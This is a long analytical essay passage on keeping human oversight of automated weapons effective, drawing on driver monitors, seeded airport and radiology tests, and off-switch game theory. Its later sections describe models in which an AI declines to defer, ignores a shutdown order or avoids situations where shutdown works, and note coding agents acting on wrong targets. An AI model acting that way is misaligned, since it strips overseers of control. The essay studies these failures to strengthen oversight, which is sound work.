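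Even a good remedy would leave some crashes among two million cars, so the 20 crashes don't prove that this one failed. NHTSA asked Tesla how far its cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which is needed to compare crash rates. The camera test is more troubling, because if covering the camera removes the improvement, a driver can undo that part of the remedy with a piece of tape.

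### Looking without understanding

Even a perfect camera would measure only where the driver looks. In experiments published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues tested whether watching the road is enough to avoid a crash. Participants drove on a test track for half an hour in a car that steered and braked almost flawlessly. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of 76 hit the object while looking at it.

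Explicit instructions about the system's limits didn't prevent these crashes either. The researchers concluded that the drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. People on a test track may also expect the experimenters to keep them safe, so the 28% figure may not apply to public roads, but the experiment shows that drivers can look at a hazard without realising that they have to act.

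Experts searching still images can also look straight at something without noticing it. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty of them didn't report it, and eye tracking found that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. An eye tracker on a weapons console could therefore confirm that an operator had looked at a picture of a school bus before approving a strike, even if the operator hadn't recognised it as a school bus.

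NHTSA is planning a study of "contextual" driver monitors, which consider what the driver ought to be looking at. According to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026), conventional monitors use the direction of the eyes and head. Contextual monitors also use the driver's heart rate, how the car is handling and whether the driver glances at hazards. In the study, 48 people would complete four ten-minute drives in a simulator, with a distracting task and a final emergency that requires them to brake or take some other action.

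Such a monitor could catch a driver who stares ahead and never looks at a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, but only if the car has detected the pedestrian. In the crashes where Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle, the software couldn't have checked whether the driver was looking at it. For the same reason, a targeting system can't assess whether its operator notices errors that the system itself hasn't detected.

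### Brain and body signals

Some researchers look for signs of overload or inattention in the body. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell of the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested this in a simulated drone mission in 2007. Participants supervised several drones and searched for targets in radar images while a computer monitored signals from their brain, heart and eyes. A neural network, trained separately on each person, classified their mental workload as high or low. When the network detected high workload during a critical part of the task, the simulation slowed the drones down to make the task easier.

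People did better when the drones slowed in response to their physiological signals than when the drones never slowed or slowed at random times. Slower drones would make the task easier at any time, so the comparison with random slowing tests whether the timing helped. The experiment is therefore evidence that physiological signals can help a system decide when to assist an operator.

However, the network learned to tell signals recorded during a hard version of the task from those recorded during an easy one, with the difficulty set by the researchers. People also move their eyes more when there is more to look at, so a network may partly detect the busier screen. And high workload doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement. An operator who checks every target carefully may show more effort than one who approves everything, so a system that treated effort as a warning sign could flag the more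 careful operator.

Signals also change from day to day because electrodes sit in slightly different places and people sleep badly or drink more coffee. In a 2012 study, James Christensen and colleagues recorded brain signals from trained participants on five days over a month. All three of their classification methods did well above chance, but they did significantly worse when trained on some days and tested on others. Two changes to the method recovered much of the loss.

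A public competition in 2021 gave teams brain recordings from 15 people who had performed cockpit-like tasks at three levels of difficulty. Teams could train on two sessions from each person and then had to identify the difficulty level in a third, recorded a week later. The best entry was right about 54% of the time, better than the 33% expected from guessing. A weapon that restricted its operator on this basis would still be wrong in almost half of its assessments.

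The models had also been trained on signals from the same participants. For a new operator, a model must either be trained on other people's signals, which is usually harder, or be calibrated in a session with that operator first. An armed force could schedule a session at the start of each shift. But participants in these experiments sat at a desk, whereas a crew under attack will sweat, shout and move, all of which disturbs electrodes.

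### Estimating trust from behaviour

Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada looked for poor calibration in people's choices. In their 2020 experiment, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. At each spot they could rely on the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The automatic inspection became less reliable in bad weather.

The method compares the chance that the automation is right with the chance that the user would be right without it. Suppose that in bad weather the automation is right in 40% of cases and the user in 80%. If the user keeps choosing the automation, the system infers over-trust and shows a prompt to reconsider. A user who keeps working by hand when the automation is better would count as under-trusting. Okamura and Yamada tried four kinds of prompt and found that simple ones significantly improved people's choices during over-trust.

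Of these trials, this one comes closest to detecting lost calibration and responding to it. The method requires both probabilities, which the experimenters could supply because they had set the drone's reliability themselves. They also inferred trust from the choice alone, so they could not distinguish a user who overestimated the automation from one who knew it was bad but wanted to finish quickly. A prompt might help in both cases.

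A weapon could use the method for known weaknesses. If tests had shown that its target recognition often fails in smoke, it could detect smoke and prompt an operator who was still approving every target. The method would not help with a new kind of camouflage, because the system's estimate of its own reliability would stay high.

Tesla's driver-assistance software already has a simpler version of such a prompt, the "FSD Degraded" alert, which appears when the cameras can't see well. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and that NHTSA has asked for every study and internal justification behind the change. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency had already expanded its investigation of the software to about 3.2 million cars in March 2026. Even when a system correctly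 detects that it has become less reliable, the manufacturer decides how clearly to warn the driver.

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's 2015 model, OPTIMo, estimates a supervisor's trust in a robot from moment to moment. It treats trust as a hidden quantity and updates the estimate from the robot's performance and the supervisor's interventions. If the robot has just made a mistake and the supervisor takes over, estimated trust falls. The researchers trained a separate version for each person, and these versions predicted trust more accurately than several earlier models.

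Xu and Dudek checked their model's predictions of trust against participants' reports of their own trust. Self-reports are a weak standard for oversight, since Skitka's students underestimated their computer and still followed its wrong instructions. Even with an accurate estimate of trust, the system would have to compare it with the robot's actual reliability to judge whether the trust was well calibrated. Xu and Dudek hoped that robots could use the model to try to increase trust, but this would make oversight worse when a supervisor rightly distrusts a faulty robot.

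### False alarms, workarounds and privacy

Suppose a monitor correctly classifies an operator as attentive or inattentive 95% of the time. That sounds excellent, but the value of an alarm depends on how often the operator is actually inattentive. This is what happens in 1,000 checks:

| Share of checks in which the operator is inattentive | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
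|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 50 | 4% |

A crew that is inattentive 2% of the time and checked once a minute would get about three false alarms an hour. If the weapon stopped at every alarm, the crew would soon want to switch the monitor off. Monitors in trains and cars reduce unnecessary stops by warning first and braking only if nobody responds.

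Waiting for several alarms in a row would get rid of random errors, but some errors recur for the same person. In 2022 the Chinese car reviewer Chang Yan complained that an XPeng car kept registering him as asleep at the wheel because his eyes are small. Designers can calibrate the monitor to each operator, but if the operator is already tired during calibration, the system may treat fatigue as normal.

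People who find a monitor annoying try to get round it. In 2018 NHTSA told a company to stop selling the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that drivers attached to the steering wheel to imitate a hand. A system's makers and owners can also weaken the monitor. In 2023 NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain a setting that might let drivers use Autopilot for long periods without prompts to touch the wheel. An armed force could lock such settings and treat a covered camera as a fault, but it would still have to decide what an air-defence gun should do when someone covers the camera during an attack.

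Operators also have good reasons to dislike a camera or an electrode that records them all day. A supervisor could use the data to discipline someone for a bad night's sleep, which would encourage tired operators to hide their fatigue. The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes. Under its explanatory text, however, detecting a pilot's or driver's fatigue does not count as emotion recognition. European car rules instead restrict the data, requiring systems that warn of drowsiness or distraction to process it inside the car, keep it from third parties and delete it immediately after processing.

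Immediate deletion protects drivers well but would be a poor rule for weapons, because investigators of a wrongful strike would want to know where the operator was looking. An armed force could keep only the minutes around each engagement and let only investigators see them. Superiors would then have little to use in a disciplinary case, but researchers would lose most of the recordings of ordinary hours, which they need to find out how often the monitor is wrong.

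## Seeded tests: checking reviewers with known answers

A seeded test measures the operator's decision itself, unlike an eye tracker. Airports have long used such tests on the staff who screen luggage X-rays, by slipping cases with known answers into their normal work.

### Artificial weapons in real luggage

Threat Image Projection (TIP) is software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. It works like this:

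1. The software picks a bag at random, usually one to four in every hundred, and places an artificial threat somewhere in its image.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
3. If the threat was artificial, a message reveals the test. The software removes the threat and the screener inspects the same bag again, since it could also contain a real one.
4. If there was no test image, a message reports that too, and staff search the bag.
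5. If the screener doesn't react within a set time, a message reports a miss.

*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes these messages. Supervisors can adjust how often tests appear, how long screeners have to decide and which threats the software uses, according to the *Threat Image Projection* page of the manufacturer, Rapiscan Systems.

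The usual score is the hit rate, the share of artificial threats that the screener catches. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores. The hit rate ignores false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect score. At an airport, the growing queue would soon reveal the problem. A weapons operator who refused every target would also pass every test that used a wrong target, and it might take longer for anyone to object.

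### What a screener's score is worth

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019 in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They repeatedly split each screener's tests into two random halves and checked how well the halves agreed. They used this to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck.

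A reliability of 0.7 is a common minimum for rough comparisons. If a low score has consequences for the person tested, psychologists recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

| Period | Tests per screener for 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Screeners saw an average of 345 tests per half-year, which would usually be enough to reach 0.8. But in the last half-year, 82% of them saw fewer than the 324 tests needed by then, so the airport had weak grounds for singling out individuals.

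The required number rose because average hit rates climbed to around 90%, which left little difference between screeners. Screeners may have become better at the job or learned the test images, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. A force that wanted to detect declining oversight would need to know whether its operators had improved or learned the tests, because operators who recognise old tests can keep a high score while getting worse at the rest of their work.

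The scores do predict performance against real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people it had recruited tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 such tests. Screeners whose hit rate on the artificial images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%.

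Screeners did better on the artificial images than in the covert tests, probably because some of the images were too easy. Buser and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, in which screeners at one airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A commander shouldn't read a 90% test score as a 90% chance of catching a real mistake. The score is more useful for comparing operators or tracking one operator over time.

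### Why people miss rare targets

Real bombs in luggage are extremely rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

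This differs from the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over a long watch, because people miss rare targets even when they can study each picture without a time limit. They tend to stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a target. Some misses are slips, since a person who has pressed "no" a hundred times may press it again before noticing the target. Letting people correct their last answer removes the effect in easy searches but not in difficult ones.

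The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about baggage screening found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in American security officers. The officers searched five sets of X-rayed bags, and threats were rare in all but the fourth. They detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

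A person who reviews a machine's targets has to catch its wrong outputs, which can be rare. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, its errors are about as rare as the items the players mostly missed. Checking a label is a different task from searching a picture for a gun, so the miss rates may not transfer, but there is little reason to expect that rarity has no effect on reviewers.

### Hidden cases in a hospital and a crime laboratory

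Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 old cases to the normal work of 14 radiologists who screened mammograms at an American hospital (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Half of the added cases had a cancer, but this raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The added cases had fictitious names and numbers, and the researchers blocked them from any official reading. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. None reported recognising a test case.

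They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The radiologists also raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory, against 20% in the clinic, though this difference could be chance. If these rates are accurate, *d′* was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so in the laboratory the radiologists were both more willing to report a cancer and better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Besides the difference in the number of cancers, the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

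The hospital study was done once, although Evans and colleagues suggested that the method could become a routine audit. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, already uses hidden cases routinely. Its quality staff invent cases and submit them as if they came from the police. Callan Hundl and colleagues reported in 2020 that analysts completed 901 such samples between 2015 and 2018 and spotted 51 as tests. A laboratory can therefore use hidden cases for years with few being spotted, at least when specialists prepare them and the analysts aren't in a hurry.

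### Measuring the problem or curing it

Seeding makes targets less rare, so it might also reduce the misses it measures. In an earlier series of experiments, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped. People searched a long run of bags, 2% of which held a target. The researchers interrupted this run with short bursts in which half the bags held a target and people received feedback. People then missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms.

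Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the tests through the work, as TIP does. Students looked for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, adding 50 tests to 150 ordinary trials raised detection on the ordinary trials from 69% to 74%, with no increase in false alarms. But in another experiment, when every test showed the same letter, detection of the other letter did not improve. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often in tests, which may explain why.

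Extra tests also take time that an organisation could spend on a second reviewer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared these options in a simulated search for tumours. Either two people checked each image, or one person did and the time saved went on test images that raised the share of targets from 4% to 44%. The tests increased both correct detections and false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from background. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the method to a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one. They also cite two studies of professionals, including the study of American security officers, in which bursts of frequent targets did improve sensitivity.

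Targets were far more common in all these experiments than they are at airports. In the T-and-O experiment, 40% of the trials in the test block contained a target, compared with a few per cent of bags under TIP. CREST's *Detecting rare targets* notes that people's expectations build up slowly and depend more on long experience than on recent cases. A modest programme could therefore work well if it runs for years, and results from the mobile game suggest that raising the frequency of a particular threat from almost zero to 1% might help a good deal. Becker and colleagues mention research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that had not, but American performance data are secret, which makes independent checks difficult. There is good evidence that seeding measures detection, but weaker evidence that it improves detection at the rates airports use.

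### Seeding a weapons console

The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 passage by the psychologist Donald Broadbent on the efficiency of people who monitor radar. It would suit some military searches well. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) compares baggage screening with operators' searches for sea mines on the displays of unmanned underwater vehicles. An artificial mine in a recorded image takes up little more than the operator's time, provided the software removes it before anyone acts on it.

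Neither the 2023 American directive nor the December 2025 Geneva text requires seeded tests. The Geneva text does not specify its measures against automation bias, and seeded tests would be an obvious one.

Seeded tests are much harder to run on strike approvals. An airport screener who fails a test causes no harm, because the bomb was never in the bag, but a weapons operator who fails to reject a wrong target has ordered an attack. The safeguard that prevents real force therefore has to work exactly when the human check has failed.

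Test cases would be safer if they stayed on the console, with no path to the weapon, and used coordinates that the weapon's own limits prevent it from attacking. A fault in one barrier would then not be enough to cause a strike. Relying on the weapon to detect a test label would be a bad design, because one lost label could send a missile to real coordinates.

Software could also mistake a real approval for a test and hold it back while a missile approaches, and crews might dismiss a real attack as another drill. Buser and colleagues warn of a related problem at airports, where screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no test image. They give this as one reason to keep running covert tests with real objects.

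Live seeding is probably a mistake when the human is on the loop. Testing whether a supervisor would stop a wrong engagement would require the console to show one that isn't happening. While the supervisor watched the simulated engagement, the real weapon would operate unsupervised.

Realistic errors are also hard to write in advance. The misclassifications that Patriot produced in tests before the Iraq war would have made excellent test cases because they were real. For an error like the one at Minab, a test could present an outdated building record, offer a recent satellite image on request and log whether the reviewer asked for it. But no set of test cases can include the mistakes that a new kind of camouflage will cause, and the experiments with letters suggest that practice on known errors may not help people notice unfamiliar ones.

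Crews would look for signs of a test. An artificial target never leads to an explosion or a damage report, and operators on the same shift talk to each other. Immediate feedback also teaches them what tests look like. Delaying feedback until the end of the shift would make the tests in the library harder to recognize, but in Becker and colleagues' work feedback seemed to help most with the targets that rarely appeared in tests. A force would also have to score operators on correct targets, to catch those who pass by refusing everything. It could take correct targets from real cases that later evidence confirmed.

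The time available for tests depends on the job. If each review takes 20 seconds and three in every hundred cases are tests, an analyst would spend just under two minutes an hour on tests. A team that reviews planned targets can easily spare that. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute for the whole decision, and a 20-second test would have taken a third of it. Software could stop inserting tests when the workload rises, but then the scores would measure the crew's performance only during quiet periods.

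### Exercises and later audits

An exercise avoids the danger of a real strike and can include a mass attack, which live seeding can't safely test. But the crew knows it is an exercise and expects trouble. The radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a session where they knew cancers were common, and a crew that faces ten machine errors in an afternoon will probably look better than it is. Making errors as rare as they are in service would require thousands of routine cases, which Evans and colleagues considered prohibitive even for a laboratory study of mammograms.

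In a later audit, experienced reviewers re-examine a random sample of past decisions. This takes no time from the crew, needs no invented cases and can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to include in a library of test cases. But it comes after the strike, and sometimes nobody ever learns the correct answer. It is also slow when the machine is rarely wrong. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and the operator misses 30% of those, auditors will find one wrong approval in about 3,300 cases. Seeding can show operators as many wrong cases in a few weeks as an audit would find in years.

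Live seeding looks worth a trial for the review of planned targets, where a strike is hours or days away, with audits to keep the library up to date. Exercises are the better choice for air defence, because a false case on the screen during an attack could cause more deaths than the measurement would prevent.

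## When the system should stop and ask

A seeded test protects people only if a bad result changes what the machine does next. Suppose an analyst has just approved three wrong targets planted as tests, and the software then identifies a real target as a military truck. It can hold, or it can ask the same analyst, who will probably approve.

### Three different questions

"Asking" can mean any of these:

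- **Clarify the instruction.** A drone swarm finds that the tank formation it was sent against has scattered, and asks whether the order covers single tanks.
- **Confirm this action.** The console shows a picture and asks whether to strike.
- **Confirm that the operator can judge it.** Before it accepts an approval, the system checks that the person has a current image, enough time and the ability to tell a right target from a wrong one.

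The American directive's duty to "obtain additional operator input" doesn't distinguish between them. Clarifying the order early usually takes the least effort. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding agents (programs that write and run code by themselves), suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of only requesting approval for each action. One answer can then settle many later cases, and the person gives it before they get tired.

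Asking operators outright whether they are fit to judge reveals little, since most will say yes. The system could instead ask a question that an inattentive operator couldn't answer, such as what is parked beside the truck. But a correct answer shows only that the operator looked at the picture, so a seeded test case is better evidence of fitness to judge.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the machine gives a target a 90% chance of being correct. A correct strike scores 1, a wrong strike scores −20, and holding fire scores 0. Operators A and B are the earlier pair with identical approval rates. A approves 98% of correct targets and 30% of wrong ones, while B approves 91.2% of targets whether they are correct or wrong.

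| Choice | From correct strikes | From wrong strikes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0.90 | −2.00 | −1.10 |
| Ask A | 0.88 | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| Ask B | 0.82 | −1.82 | −1.00 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is the best choice when A is at the console, but the machine should hold when B is. The numbers only illustrate the structure of the decision, and the 20 is not an estimate of what civilian lives are worth relative to trucks.

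At this level of confidence, asking is better than holding only if the operator approves correct targets at least 2.2 times as often as wrong ones. A's ratio is 3.3 and B's is 1. If A goes from rejecting 70% of wrong targets to rejecting 50%, the ratio falls just below 2 and holding becomes better. Detecting that same decline took about 35 known cases, so the machine could keep asking A for many hours after it should have stopped.

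It may be uncertain whether the operator is like A or like B. Asking is worthwhile only if the probability of A is at least 78%. If that probability starts at 50%, one seeded case can determine whether the machine should ask. A correct rejection raises the probability to 89%, and a wrong approval lowers it to 25%.

Questions also take time and attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns separate penalties to the machine's question and the person's review. If the person trusts the machine and doesn't review the action, the question adds a penalty without changing anything. In the example, any penalty above 0.28 makes holding better than asking even A.

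### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard explanation of why software that has already calculated the best action should still wait for a person. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to approve the plan or switch the robot off. The robot aims to serve the person but is unsure how much the person would value the action.

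Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Its estimate of the hotel's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice accepts only when the value is positive. This happens 60% of the time, and the average value is then 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth more because Alice refuses when the hotel's value to her is negative.

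The gain from asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. With a range of −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Rob mishears Alice's yes or no 2% of the time, asking is worth about 39.7, and Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth also points out that some reasonable designs might not value information at all. For example, a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it.

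Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend the model to people who make mistakes. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its incentive to wait is

Δ = *σ*² × E[*π*′] − |*μ*| × P(*C*)

Here *π*′ is how much the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, E[*π*′] is its average, and P(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. For someone like B, whose approvals are unrelated to the quality of the target, *π*′ is zero, so Δ can't be positive and the machine never gains by waiting. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

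*The Oversight Game* (2025) treats this model as a special case in which the person always examines the machine's proposals. In the paper's more general model, the person can also choose not to look, which is closer to what happens at a real console.

### Doubting the overseer

The toddler example is troubling when the machine is a weapon. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot has less incentive to let itself be switched off when it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational.

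If the machine's confidence in the strike example rises to 96%, acting alone scores 0.16, asking A scores 0.70 and asking B scores 0.15. A machine that maximised this score would consult A, but if it learned that B was on duty, it would strike without asking. Monitoring meant to detect bad oversight would then lead the weapon to act with no oversight at all.

Some researchers think machines should eventually have this freedom. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders. If the person sometimes errs, the robot can do better by acting on its own estimate than by following every order. But that requires a good model of the person. In simulations where the model left out things the person cared about, the robot could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. For instance, a targeting program with no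 concept of a school might treat an operator's refusal to bomb one as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model would have led it to the same actions. If the match is poor, it keeps obeying. They conclude that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which there is a 10% chance of a sign error in the machine's goal, and a machine with the error ignores the order to shut down. Half of those cases end in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no human strategy makes the machine worth using. If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown order, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. This fix fails if the machine can find a way to avoid the situations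 in which the shutdown button works.

A system may also have good evidence that it has more information than its operator. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI that sees everything the human sees has no incentive to defer, even to a perfectly rational human. A weapon with sensors that its operator can't read may be close to that position. Showing the operator more may not fix this, because in some of the paper's examples a better-informed human gives the AI reason to defer less often.

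The most sensible reply is that a failed test can stop the machine from acting on that operator's approval, but never allows it to act without approval. At 96% confidence with B on duty, the weapon would hold and forgo the 0.16 per case that acting alone would score. That is a small loss, especially as the 96% may be wrong. If the machine's true accuracy were 94%, acting alone would score −0.26.

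*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds half of this rule into the machine's goals. The design weights deference so heavily that no reward for the task can outweigh it, so the machine always waits for the person when it can. But Nayebi shows that a machine can accept every correction and still do more harm than good, and his proof that the design benefits people assumes that the person is vigilant.

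The term "vigilant" comes from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023). A vigilant person orders a shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the machine continue would be worse than stopping it. B isn't vigilant, and a machine that always asked B and always obeyed would lose about 1.0 per case at 90% confidence. The rule therefore needs its other half, which is that the machine must sometimes decline to act on an approval.

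Commanders might object that a weapon is also out of control if it blocks an approved strike. The block should therefore follow from a test threshold that the commander set in advance, and someone other than the operator in question should be able to lift the block.

### Learning to defer

Long before there were AI agents, engineers studied when a machine should pass a case to a person. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to classify something. The system should decline when its confidence is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error would be compared with declining. In the strike example, with no operator to ask, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

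Chow's rule ignores how good the person receiving the difficult cases is at deciding them. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel trained systems that take this into account, and called the method learning to defer. The system learns from past cases, including what the person decided, and passes on new cases where the person is likely to do better. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. The method's weakness is that how tired a radiologist is tonight can't be inferred from the radiologist's past decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* notes that later versions account for fatigue or for a limit on the number of reviews.

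Robots often asked for help because they physically needed it. The CoBots, which carried out errands at Carnegie Mellon University from about 2010, had no arms and asked people to press the lift buttons. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues presented in 2023, asks because an instruction is ambiguous. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two, it works like this:

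1. Beforehand, the designers collect example tasks with known right actions and record how confident a language model was in each of them.
2. They set a threshold that, say, 85% of the right actions would pass.
3. On a new task, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is above the threshold. If only one is left it acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The method guarantees that the right action will be among the options about 85% of the time, but only if the new tasks resemble the examples. It also relies on the person to choose correctly.

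### Whether AI agents notice ambiguity

In QuestBench, a 2025 test, Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang gave language models problems with one missing fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. Models at the time did well on school mathematics but chose correctly in only 40–50% of logic and planning problems. Models sometimes failed to find the right question even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

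Agents trained to ask can do well on vague requests. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its method asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. The overall accuracy is more informative, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the vague instructions. QuestBench measures a different skill, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure progress.

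*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a more worrying result for oversight. Coding agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, and signs that a mistake would do widespread damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour. The paper tested five set-ups of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of tasks in running software systems, all based on real incidents. The instructions varied in how clearly they stated the goal and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do.

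Potential damage should weigh heavily in whether the system asks. If the penalty for a wrong strike were 1 instead of 20 in the example above, acting alone would score 0.80 and asking A would score 0.85, so even a small penalty for asking would justify acting alone. With a penalty of 20 for a wrong strike, acting alone is the worst choice in the table.

Test results may not carry over from one product to another. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that the same change to the software that runs a model can raise one model's success rate and lower another's. Tests may also overstate how much asking helps. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much an agent's work improves with each question, using a tool that answers from the complete original instructions. This isolates the agent's skill at asking, but a real operator may be as unsure as the agent.

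### How people respond to frequent requests

Companies that sell coding agents have some of the best data on what people do when software keeps asking for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

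Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step, which would be a move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support that interpretation. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. An interruption doesn't show that the user was watching for dangerous actions. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and privacy rules prevented the company from checking the underlying data by hand.

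The agent also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. In about 35% of its stops, the agent offered the user a choice of approaches. In 13% it sought to clarify a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval. Checking whether the user could judge the answer was not among the common reasons for stopping.

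Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence that reviewers wear out. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and the approval rate doesn't show whether users can recognize the dangerous ones. In what amounts to a seeded test, the company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

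The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we don't know how well they told harmless commands from dangerous ones. If they approved harmless commands at the users' rate of 97%, that was only 1.1 times the rate at which they approved dangerous ones. In the strike example, asking people who approve at those rates would score −0.86.

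Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This gap is consistent with the advice to settle the goal before the work starts, though plans may also contain more to disagree with.

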